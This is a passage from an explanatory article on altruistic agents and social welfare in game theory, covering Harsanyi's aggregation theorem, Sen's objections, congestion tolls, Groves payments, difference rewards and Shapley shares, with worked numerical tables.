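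Rankings also leave out information that seems to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives the example of taking some of Peter's money and giving it to Paul. Peter is against this and Paul is for it, whichever of them is rich. A rule based only on their preferences must therefore treat taking from the rich to give to the poor the same as the reverse.

A weighted sum avoids Arrow's impossibility result because it uses the sizes of payoffs as well as their order. But the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if those sizes can't be compared between agents.

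The problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if someone records the second agent's payoffs in units half as large, which doubles their numerical values.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Total | Second agent's doubled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4, 4 | 8 | 4, 8 | 12 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1, 6 | 7 | 1, 12 | 13 |
| Only the second cooperates | 6, 1 | 7 | 6, 2 | 8 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 4 | 6 |

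Selfish agents behave as before, since doubling does not change which payoffs are larger. Two full altruists used to cooperate, but with the new numbers the second defects while the first still cooperates, even though only the units have changed. The agents could undo the effect if the first gave the second's payoff a weight of ½ and the second gave the first's a weight of 2. To choose those weights, they would have to know that two of the second agent's new units are worth one of the first's, and Arrow's framework leaves out such comparisons between agents.

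### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument in 1955 for adding payoffs together. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome, and has three premises:

1. Each agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The social ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
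3. If every agent finds one lottery at least as good as another, then it is at least as good socially. If some agent also finds it better, then it is better socially.

Social welfare is therefore a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, λ_1u_1 + … + λ_nu_n, with positive weights. This is the form for which altruism weights can make every agent pursue the same goal.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the reasoning with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. Suppose also that a strawberry has a utility of 0.5 for Bob.

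Now compare two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. In one, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the other, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by the third premise the lotteries are equally good. By the second premise, their average social values are then equal. If two coconuts have a social value of 0, it follows that

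W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

When Bob gets a coconut for certain, only Ann's prospects can vary, so the social ranking must follow hers. If λ_A is the social value of giving Ann a banana, then giving her an apple is worth 0.6λ_A. The same reasoning for Bob gives W = 0.6λ_A + 0.5λ_B.

The premises do not determine λ_A and λ_B. If both are 0.5, giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry has a value of 0.55, which is better than giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana, at 0.5. If λ_A is 0.1 and λ_B is 0.9, the second allocation is better, at 0.9 compared with 0.51. A judge with either pair of weights satisfies every premise. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), who defend a link between the theorem and classical utilitarianism, concede that they do not derive equal weights either.

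Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights by also assuming a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This principle makes sense only if different people's levels of well-being can be compared. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding utilities, but it does not remove the need to compare agents. Mongin (1994) quotes Sen's demand for weights that do not depend on the utilities being added. But Harsanyi's theorem starts from one fixed set of preferences, so it allows Ann's weight to change whenever her tastes do.

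Critics have also attacked the premises. Peter Diamond questioned the second in 1967. Suppose one dose of medicine could go to either of two equally ill patients, and the two outcomes are equally good. Expected utility then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to one of them, but many people would find the coin toss fairer. The third premise is doubtful when agents disagree about probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

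### Utility and well-being

In his best-known objection, Sen accepts the theorem but disputes what its utilities measure. They describe how an agent ranks risky prospects, and they may not be proportional to the agent's well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. If two people each have 5 units of well-being, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is about 3.2. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a rule that adds utilities ranks the equal distribution higher, while a rule that adds well-being ranks the two the same.

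Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes a scale of well-being that may not exist. People can often tell which of two lives is better for someone without a fixed meaning for "twice as good". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to its edges, its faces or its volume. On Greaves's view, Harsanyi was entitled to use expected utility to fix the meaning, and the remaining dispute is about words. In a related defence, John Broome and Mathias Risse identify a feature of expected utility theory that Sen and Weymark had overlooked. Weymark (2005) considers this defence in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* but does not think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

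Greaves's reply is more convincing for well-being, which has no agreed unit, than for payoffs that already have one, such as travel time in minutes. Harsanyi's theorem supports minimising total minutes only if each driver is indifferent between a certain trip of 30 minutes and an even chance of 20 or 40. If drivers prefer the certain trip, the theorem supports minimising the total of some other function of travel time, in which going from 30 to 40 minutes counts for more than going from 20 to 30.

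### Preferences about other people's lives

Even if payoffs are comparable, it may be wrong to count all of them. Sen's liberal paradox (1970) involves two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

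Suppose each person has the final say over whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of preferences, avoid cycles, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

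The table uses numbers that fit these rankings to show what the paradox means for altruists. Its last column counts only what each man gains or loses from his own reading.

| Outcome | Lewd's payoff | Prude's payoff | Total | Total from own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Lewd reads | 3 | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both men are full altruists and count every preference, Prude reads a book he dislikes to please Lewd. If Prude refuses, Lewd doesn't read it either, to spare Prude's feelings. In both cases, one man's opinion of the other's reading outweighs what the reader himself wants. Stronger disapproval also gets more weight under this rule, so an intolerant person has more influence over other people's lives than a tolerant one.

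Altruists who count only the last column would let Lewd read in peace. The standard definition of altruistic utility takes a similar approach, because it gives weight to material payoffs, which exclude concern for others. Agents that care about each other's utilities also count preferences about other people's lives, including spiteful ones. But excluding all such preferences would also exclude a parent's grief at a child's illness, and few people would say that this grief should count for nothing.

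Some economists and philosophers reject Sen's way of describing rights, and others restrict the theorem to people whose preferences are not "meddlesome". A designer of altruistic agents can similarly choose which payoffs to include, but must do so before setting any weights.

### Sum, product or worst-off agent

Suppose Ann and Bob share 12 hours on a machine. Ann gets 3 units of payoff per hour and Bob gets 1. The table compares three ways of dividing the time, each best by one measure.

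| Hours (Ann, Bob) | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Worst-off agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0 | 36, 0 | **36** | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 6 | 18, 6 | 24 | **108** | 6 |
| 3, 9 | 9, 9 | 18 | 81 | **9** |

Maximising the sum of payoffs gives all the time to Ann because she gets more out of each hour. Maximising the worst-off agent's payoff makes payoffs equal but halves the total. The product, which economists call Nash welfare, is a compromise. It is zero if anyone gets nothing, but maximising it lets Ann keep some of the benefit of being more productive.

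Maximising the product is also known as proportional fairness, which engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunications networks. At a proportionally fair outcome, no change can make the agents' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. When Ann and Bob both have payoffs of 9, giving Ann one more hour raises her payoff by 33% and lowers Bob's by 11%, so the product rises. When Ann has 18 and Bob has 6, the same change raises her payoff by 17% and lowers his by 17%, so the product does not rise.

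*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a less demanding rule, under which partly altruistic agents could agree to reject any outcome if another has at least as high a total and shares it more fairly. The rule would not settle the choice between the three divisions here, because each step towards equality reduces the total.

The three measures also depend on different features of the payoff numbers. The next table gives the best division of the hours under each measure after a change in how the payoffs are recorded.

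| Change | Sum | Product | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 0 | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| Ann's payoff per hour becomes ½ instead of 3 | 0, 12 | 6, 6 | 8, 4 |
| Bob's payoff is always 6 higher | 12, 0 | 9, 3 | 4½, 7½ |

The sum requires comparable differences, so one unit must mean the same for Ann as for Bob, but it doesn't matter where either scale starts. The worst-off measure requires comparable levels to identify who is worse off. The product ranks outcomes the same way whatever units each agent uses, because multiplying Ann's payoffs by a constant multiplies every product by that constant. However, it needs a meaningful zero for each agent. For example, if the extra 6 units are savings that Bob already had, someone must decide whether to count them.

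Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if levels and differences are comparable but the zero is arbitrary, only two kinds of rule satisfy Arrow's conditions together with some further requirements, such as treating all agents alike. One kind ranks outcomes by the sum of payoffs, except possibly when totals are tied. The other ranks them by the worst-off agent's payoff and breaks ties by the second worst-off agent's, then the third's, and so on.

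### Altruism with logarithms

Agents can also use altruism weights to pursue the product. If all payoffs are positive, maximising their product is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Xu and colleagues, who also trained learning agents on this objective in a game called CleanUp, therefore replace each payoff in the altruistic utility with its logarithm:

v_i = log u_i + α · (sum of log u_j over all other agents j)

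At α = 1, every agent maximises the logarithm of the product, so they all share one goal again. The weight an agent puts on another's payoff now depends on how well off both are. When Ann has 18 and Bob has 6, a fully altruistic Ann gives a small gain for Bob three times the weight of the same gain for herself, while Bob gives her gains a third of the weight of his own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1, an agent that defects against a cooperator raises its own payoff from 4 to 6 and lowers the other's from 4 to 1. By Xu and colleagues' formula, joint cooperation is an equilibrium if

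α ≥ log(6/4)/log(4/1) ≈ 0.29

This is less than half the ⅔ that agents need when they weight payoffs directly, but it does not rule out joint defection. An agent that switches to cooperating while the other defects lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1 and raises the other's from 2 to 6, so it will switch only if α is above log(2/1)/log(6/2), or about 0.63.

| Altruism weight | Equilibria with payoffs | Equilibria with logarithms |
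|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Both defect | Both defect |
| 0.25 to 0.29 | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
| 0.29 to 0.63 | One cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| 0.63 to 0.67 | One cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate |
| Above 0.67 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

The difference comes from when an agent has the strongest incentive to defect. With ordinary payoffs, that incentive is stronger against a cooperator than against a defector, so one agent exploits the other at intermediate values of α.

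Logarithms measure proportional changes. Against a cooperator, defecting raises an agent's payoff by half and cuts the other agent's by three-quarters. Against a defector, it doubles the agent's payoff, from 1 to 2, and cuts the other's by two-thirds, from 6 to 2. The temptation to defect is now stronger against a defector, so each agent wants to match the other's choice.

Between 0.29 and 0.63, the logarithmic version therefore replaces exploitation with a coordination problem. Each agent gets at least 2 in equilibrium, the same as selfish agents would get, whereas the other version can leave a cooperator with 1. But if the agents expect each other to defect, their total payoff stays at 4, compared with 7 under exploitation.

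These thresholds depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't affect agents that weight payoffs directly, because the constant cancels out when they compare two actions. It can affect agents that weight the logarithms of payoffs, because they compare proportional changes, which the constant alters.

| Constant added | Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Joint cooperation is stable from | Joint defection is stable up to |
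|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 5.1, 3.1, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 0 | 6, 4, 2, 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 7, 5, 3, 2 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 16, 14, 12, 11 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

When the lone cooperator's payoff is close to zero, even full altruists can be stuck in joint defection, because if one of them switched to cooperating, the product of their payoffs would fall from 1.21 to 0.51. Adding 10 to the payoffs brings exploitation back for α between 0.30 and 0.55. As the added constant grows, proportional changes in payoffs become nearly proportional to absolute changes, and the thresholds approach the original ⅔ and ¼.

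Xu and colleagues do not fully settle where zero should be. Their general definition first subtracts the lowest payoff in the game, which here would leave the lone cooperator with 0. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, any positive α would make joint cooperation stable, but joint defection would also remain stable at every α. For their analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they instead assume that payoffs are positive and leave them unchanged. Zero could also be set at what each agent would get without an agreement, as in Nash's bargaining solution. If that means joint defection, the lone cooperator's payoff becomes −1, which has no logarithm.

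The logarithmic version does not depend on the arbitrary scale of each agent's payoffs, since doubling one agent's payoffs leaves all its thresholds unchanged. However, someone still has to decide which payoff counts as zero. That may be reasonable for data rates or harvested food, where zero has a natural meaning, but it is harder to justify for payoffs that a designer made up to represent a preference.

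### When some agents count for more

Unequal welfare weights affect who bears risk. In Butler and colleagues' model, robots with a lower value take on more of the danger because W gives their losses less weight. This is easy to defend if the robots have no welfare of their own, because their payoffs then stand for the interests of the team's owner, who would rather lose a cheap robot than an expensive one. The defence is weaker if the robots carry passengers, since a vehicle's price doesn't reflect how much the people in it matter.

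Applying the same method to people is much more contentious. Suppose a dispatcher gives two rescue workers weights of 40 and 15 because the first cost more to train. The first would face a 1% risk of serious injury, and the second a 2.5% risk. The weighted risks are 0.4 and 0.375, so the dispatcher sends the second worker, which makes an injury two and a half times as likely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's principle of impartiality rules this out if an injury would be equally bad for either worker, because it then makes no difference which of them is hurt.

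If losing the better-trained worker would mean fewer rescues later, the dispatcher has a good reason to protect that worker, but this does not require unequal weights. W can include the payoffs of the people who would go without rescue, at the same weight as everyone else's. The worker's skill then matters because it helps others, without making an injury to that worker worse in itself.

Impartiality also does not require every λ to be equal. If one driver's delay is measured in minutes and another's in hours, the second driver's payoff needs a weight 60 times as large for the two to count equally. A welfare weight can convert units, reflect a judgement about whose interests matter more, or do both. If a designer gives only the final weight, the people it affects cannot see that judgement.

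## Payments and designed rewards compared with altruism

A selfish agent will act like a full altruist if it is paid the sum of everyone else's payoffs. Adding any amount that does not depend on the agent's choice will not change what it chooses. Road tolls are the oldest application of this idea.

### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

If a road takes ℓ(x) minutes when x units of traffic use it, extra traffic adds to total travel time at the rate

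ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

Full altruists count both terms, but selfish drivers bear only the first. A marginal-cost toll charges them for the second, x · ℓ′(x).

In Pigou's example, the narrow road takes x hours, so the toll is also worth x hours. The toll splits drivers evenly between the two roads, which is the optimum. But drivers on the narrow road now spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll worth another half-hour, so no driver is better off than before. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, and drivers benefit only if they get it back in a form that does not depend on their route. Altruists would reach the same traffic pattern without a toll.

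An authority that charges money also has to know what drivers' time is worth. If it assumes $20 an hour, a driver who values an hour at $40 will give the toll half the intended weight, like an altruist with α = ½. A driver who values an hour at $10 will give it double weight, and one who ignores tolls is selfish. Such a mixed population can do worse than a purely selfish one, as in Brown's three-road example.

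Better-designed tolls can reduce this risk. *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2024) describes a simple setting in which scaled marginal-cost tolls guarantee a significant improvement even if the designer does not know how sensitive drivers are to them. *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2024) proves that taxes can, in principle, bring selfish traffic arbitrarily close to the optimum despite uncertainty about the system.

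Very large tolls show how this is possible. Suppose the toll on every road is k times ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x), and a driver gives it s times the intended weight. The driver's cost is then

ℓ(x) + sk · (ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x))

As k grows, the second part dominates, so all drivers who respond to tolls choose routes almost as full altruists would. In Pigou's example, the ordinary toll puts 67% of drivers on the narrow road if they all have s = ½, and 33% if they all have s = 2. With k = 10, the figures are 55% and 51%. However, each driver then pays a toll equivalent to at least ten hours of travel for a trip of an hour or less.

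With whole cars, the toll on a road with x drivers is (x − 1)(ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)), the delay that each driver causes the others. In the four-driver game, a third driver on the narrow road would pay a toll worth 2 minutes in addition to the 3-minute trip, so the 4-minute trip on the wide road is better. Because the toll gives drivers the same incentives as full altruism, it also produces the same bad equilibria. For linear travel times, the worst-case ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time rises from 2.5 without tolls to 3 with them.

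Meir and Parkes reach a more optimistic result in *When are Marginal Congestion Tolls Optimal?*, which shows that all equilibria under these tolls are near-optimal in games with many players. The two findings are compatible. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) explains that limit results like this one keep the network fixed as the number of drivers grows, whereas the worst-case network changes with that number.

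### Payments that make honesty pay

An authority can set a toll using only traffic counts and travel times, which it can measure. In other settings, often only the agents know their own payoffs, and they may lie about them. Nisan notes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that if an organiser gives an item for free to whoever claims to value it most, everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

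Groves payments, named after the economist Theodore Groves, remove that reason. Every agent reports its payoff from each possible outcome, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Agent i then receives

(sum of the other agents' reported payoffs from that outcome) − h_i

where h_i may depend on the others' reports but not on agent i's. Agent i therefore ends up with its own true payoff plus the others' reported payoffs, minus something it cannot influence. If it reports honestly, the organiser maximises exactly this sum. No lie can do better, whatever the others report.

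A common choice for h_i, the Clarke rule, is the highest total the other agents could have had if agent i's wishes did not count. Each agent then pays for the loss it causes the others. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of three plans for a workshop they share. Bob's best plan gives him $8, so Ann pays $8 minus whatever Bob gets from the chosen plan. Ann's best plan gives her $10, so Bob pays $10 minus whatever she gets.

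| Plan | Payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Total | Payments (Ann, Bob) | Left after paying (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10, $0 | $10 | $8, $0 | $2, $0 |
| B | $6, $7 | $13 | $1, $4 | $5, $3 |
| C | $0, $8 | $8 | $0, $10 | $0, −$2 |

Without payments, Ann would prefer plan A and could get it by claiming it was worth $20 to her. With payments, Ann ends up with the total minus $8 and Bob with the total minus $10, so both want plan B.

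The drawback is that the payments need not balance. Ann and Bob pay $5 between them, and they cannot swap their payments without giving Bob a reason to lie. If Bob received Ann's payment, he could report that plan B was worth only $5 to him. The organiser would still choose plan B, but Ann would pay $3 instead of $1, so Bob would gain $2.

In other cases the payments leave a deficit. If a seller values an item at $3, a buyer values it at $8, and no one pays or receives anything without a trade, the buyer pays $3 and the seller receives $8, so someone else must supply the other $5. If a bridge costs $100 and its two users value it at $60 and $70, they pay $30 and $40 respectively, which leaves $30 of the cost uncovered. Nisan describes both shortfalls as unavoidable. There is little room to redesign the payments. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) recounts that earlier researchers had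 shown that only Groves payments make honesty a dominant action while maximising the total value.

### Which goals honest reports can serve

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that this approach works for only one kind of welfare function. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) sets out the conditions. There are at least three possible outcomes, an agent's value for each can be any number, money counts one for one alongside these values, and the rule can select any outcome without randomising. If honesty is a dominant action for everyone, the rule must choose the outcome a that maximises

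λ_1u_1(a) + λ_2u_2(a) + … + λ_nu_n(a) + C_a

where C_a is a fixed bonus for that outcome. The payments that achieve this have a familiar form. By a formula in *Mechanisms with Payments*, agent i receives each other agent's reported payoff multiplied by λ_j/λ_i, plus C_a/λ_i, minus a term it cannot influence. The ratios λ_j/λ_i are the same weights that make altruists jointly maximise a weighted sum.

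A rule that protects the worst-off agent illustrates the problem with other goals. Suppose Bob values plan A at 3 and plan B at 5.

| Ann's true payoffs (A, B) | Lowest payoff under A | Lowest payoff under B | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 13, 11 | 3 | 5 | B |

Given Bob's report, Ann's payment can depend only on which plan she gets. If two reports led to the same plan at different prices, she would choose the cheaper one. She reports honestly in the first case only if plan A costs her at most 1 more than plan B, and in the second only if it costs her at least 2 more. No payments can satisfy both conditions.

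If altruists already knew each other's payoffs, they could all adopt the worst-off agent's payoff as their goal, so private information is an obstacle as well as selfishness. Roberts' theorem is also less restrictive when the possible payoffs are limited, for example when each agent cares only about whether it wins a single item.

### Difference rewards

A designer of robots or software can give agents rewards without paying anyone. The simplest choice is to reward every agent with W, but an agent then finds it hard to tell how much of a change in W was its own doing. The difference reward is

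D_i = W − (what W would be if agent i had taken a default action and the others had acted as they did)

The default might be to do nothing. If agent i switches actions while the others keep theirs, the second term stays the same, because it does not depend on what agent i actually did. Therefore

ΔD_i = ΔW

When an agent changes its action, a full altruist's utility and a difference reward both change by ΔW, the change in social welfare. Agents of either kind therefore have the same best replies and the same equilibria, including the bad ones. A marginal-cost toll has the same effect as a difference reward whose default action is to stay at home. When three of the four drivers take the narrow road, total travel time is 13 minutes. Without one of those three, it would be 8 minutes, so that driver's difference reward is −5. This matches the driver's 3-minute trip plus a toll worth 2 minutes.

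Difference rewards are easier to learn from because subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from other agents. Suppose each of 100 agents is learning whether to work, which adds 1 to W, or rest, which adds 0, while the other 99 still choose at random. If every agent receives W, the others' choices shift an agent's reward by about 5 in either direction, which hides the effect of its own choice. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference of 1 equalled two standard errors. With rest as the default, the difference reward is 1 for working and 0 for resting, so trying each action once is enough.

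*Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) attributes the clearer signal to a reward that depends only on the agent's own actions. This is exactly true only if contributions add up, as they do here. On a road, the delay a driver causes depends on how many other drivers are there, so some noise remains.

The choice of default action does not affect which action is best, but it can affect how noisy the reward is. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes an alternative called aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average W over the actions the agent might currently take. *COSAC* (2026) measures noise by how much an agent's reward varies with its teammates' actions, and finds aristocrat utility the easiest reward of this type to learn from when agents act simultaneously. When actions vary continuously, as a robot's speed does, there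 may be no natural way to do nothing, so *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) picks the default from the agent's own experience.

Working out what would have happened can take a lot of computation. Teams of language models may have to generate long texts again, which *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tries to reduce. The comparison can also be misleading. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe part of a scan and another combines their findings. Removing one description puts the combining agent in an unfamiliar situation, so the difference partly measures how well that agent handles a missing description. This does not change which description gets the highest reward, but it can make the reward a less clear signal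 of what each description contributed.

### Rewards that do better than altruism

Since these methods reproduce full altruism, they have the same worst case. Paccagnan and colleagues looked for the best local toll, which depends only on a road's own travel-time function and current traffic. The table gives the highest possible price of anarchy when travel times are polynomials of a given degree.

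| Degree | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best local toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.012 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13 | 5.101 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 15.551 |

The best local tolls come close to earlier tolls that used information about the whole network, which guarantee 2, 5 and 15. For a road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers, Paccagnan and colleagues' formula gives the following costs per driver, including any toll or subsidy:

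| Drivers on the road | Selfish | Full altruist | Best local rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 2.58 |

Altruism makes drivers more averse to crowding, while the best local rule makes them less averse to it. (The rule as written subsidises crowded roads. Multiplying the costs on all roads by about 2 leaves drivers' choices the same and turns the subsidies into tolls.)

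A version of the earlier three-agent game shows why less aversion can help. Each driver can take either their own main and minor roads, or the other two drivers' main roads and one of their minor roads. In this version, each road takes as many minutes to drive as it has drivers. If all three use their own roads, each trip takes 2 minutes. If all three take the alternative, each main road has two drivers and each minor road has one, so each trip takes 5 minutes.

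| | Cost of staying | Cost of returning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish driver | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Full altruist | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Best local rule | 1.50 + 1.50 + 1 = 4.01 | 2.02 + 1.50 = 3.52 |

A driver who returns alone swaps three roads for two more crowded ones. An altruistic driver refuses because the move would delay others, and a selfish driver has no reason to move. The best local rule gives crowding less weight than the number of roads, so the driver returns and the bad equilibrium disappears.

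The same rule does badly in the four-driver game. It leaves the wide road's cost at 4, while the narrow road costs only 2.58 even with four drivers on it, so all four take the narrow road. Their total is 16 minutes, whereas full altruists would reach the optimum of 12. The rule with the best guarantee across all networks can therefore be a poor choice for a particular network. Paccagnan and colleagues leave open how designing for the worst case affects less pessimistic measures.

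The worst cases may be fragile. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in a game that reaches the highest price of anarchy, with or without local tolls, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the optimum. The selfish drivers above are an example, since each takes 5 minutes either way. If agents strongly prefer their equilibrium actions, the equilibrium must be relatively efficient. The difference between guarantees of 3 and 2.012 is therefore a poor guide to how agents will usually fare.

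Rewards can also improve on altruism when agents spread out to cover sites. In an earlier example, one agent covers site 1 but could cover site 2, while another could cover only site 1 and does nothing. An altruist gets no reward for covering a site that someone else already covers, so neither agent has a reason to move. If two agents at the same site instead receive ½ each, the idle agent joins site 1, even though this adds nothing to welfare. The other agent then prefers site 2, where it gets 1, and the agents reach the best outcome, with both sites covered.

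In *The Risks and Rewards of Conditioning Noncooperative Designs to Additional Information*, Paccagnan and Marden study how to design agents' rewards. With at most two agents per site, the ½ rule reduces the worst case from 2 to 1.5. With no limit on agents per site, the best rule guarantees a worst case of about 1.58.

*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, by Paccagnan and Gairing, shows that well-chosen taxes match the guarantee of the best polynomial-time algorithm that dictates every player's action. A planner with full control over every agent might therefore do no better in practice than one who sets taxes, because finding the optimum can take too long.

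### What agents and designers need to know

Altruists need to know how their actions affect others, but a driver facing a marginal-cost toll needs to know only the travel time and the price, because the authority has already worked out the effect on others. Difference rewards fall between the two in how much information they require. Li and Marden note in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* that what an agent must know to compute one depends on the structure of W, and may be more than the agent can observe. In their own design, agents keep estimates of everyone's choices, which they update by exchanging information with neighbours. If the total cost is convex and the communication network meets some mild conditions, every equilibrium is optimal.

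Designers can also lack information. In the site problem, the best reward depends on how many agents might choose the same site. Suppose the designer knows only that the number is at most ten, and it is actually three. A reward designed for ten guarantees 1.58 by Paccagnan and Marden's formulas. Designing for three would improve this only to 1.57, while designing for two would worsen it to 1.70. Designing for the upper limit is therefore safer.

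Altruists who lack information can ask each other for it, but only full altruists can count on honest answers. If the others are honest, a full altruist cannot gain by lying, because honest reports lead the group to pick the outcome with the highest true total. Partial altruists may still lie. With α = ½, Ann values plan A at 10 and plan B at 6 + ½ · 7 = 9.5, so she would exaggerate to get plan A. She has this incentive as long as α is below 4/7.

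Groves payments provide a stronger guarantee for selfish agents, since honesty is best for each of them even if others lie. But that guarantee can fail if the agents are already altruistic. Under the Clarke rule, Bob pays $4 because plan A is worth $4 more to Ann than plan B. If Ann reports that plan A is worth only $6, the organiser still chooses plan B and her own payment stays the same, but Bob pays nothing. So if Ann cares about Bob at all, she has a reason to lie. The lie is harmless here, but the organiser can no longer assume that reports are true.

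### When designers can choose preferences

A company that builds a team of robots can decide what each one maximises. It can use altruistic weights, difference rewards or a reward that departs from W. These rewards are only numbers in a program, so they need not add up to the value the team produces. For example, if two robots must both act to complete a job worth 10, each has a difference reward of 10. Paying two people this way would cost 20, whereas Shapley shares, another way to reward contributions, would add up to 10.

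People and firms have goals of their own, so a designer usually has to work with payments, prices or rules. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Jennings and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for choosing these incentives. The method simulates selfish agents as they learn to respond to a set of incentives, measures the result, adjusts the incentives and repeats. The designer's score can include the cost of the incentives. The paper tests the method in simulations of a logistics problem with 2,000 agents and of traffic in part of London. The method requires a good model of what the agents want, and the paper's theory covers only potential games.

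A company that owns a fleet of self-driving cars can program them to take account of the delay they cause each other. If private owners can choose how their cars pick routes, an altruistic setting will make their trips longer, and they may switch it off unless a toll offsets the time saved by the selfish route.

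## Bargaining, coalitions and fair shares compared with altruism

A car owner who would switch off an altruistic setting might still sign a contract that pays for the lost time. Cooperative game theory studies such agreements. It assumes that agents can make binding commitments, and is used to predict which groups will form and how they will divide the gain. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) contrasts it with non-cooperative theory, which predicts what players do when they cannot bind themselves to a coalition. The altruistic agents described so far belong to non-cooperative theory, because each one chooses alone.

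Engineers often use "cooperative" in another sense. Butler and colleagues call a game cooperative when all agents give each other full weight (γ_ij = 1), and researchers who train learning agents use the word for tasks in which every agent receives the same reward. Such agents share one objective, so they need neither a contract nor a rule for dividing the gain.

### Dividing the pay for a job

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which three agents clear a warehouse. Suppose the agents are Ann, Ben and Cara, a client pays them $1 for each pallet they move, and they can divide the money as they like.

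| Who works together | Pay |
|---|---|
| Ann alone, or Ben alone | $10 |
| Cara alone | $4 |
| Ann and Ben | $26 |
| Cara and either of the others | $16 |
| All three | $36 |

A division is in the core if it pays out the whole $36 and no group could earn more by leaving to work on its own. Ann and Ben could earn $26 without Cara, so she can get at most $10. She could earn $4 alone, so she must get at least that. By the same reasoning, Ann and Ben must each get between $10 and $20. Any division of the $36 within these limits is in the core.

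The Shapley value pays each agent the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the agents could arrive. Cara adds $4 if she arrives first, $6 if she arrives second and $10 if she arrives last. These positions are equally likely, so her share is $6.67. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable agents get equal shares.
- An agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
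- An agent's share of two combined jobs is the sum of its shares of each.

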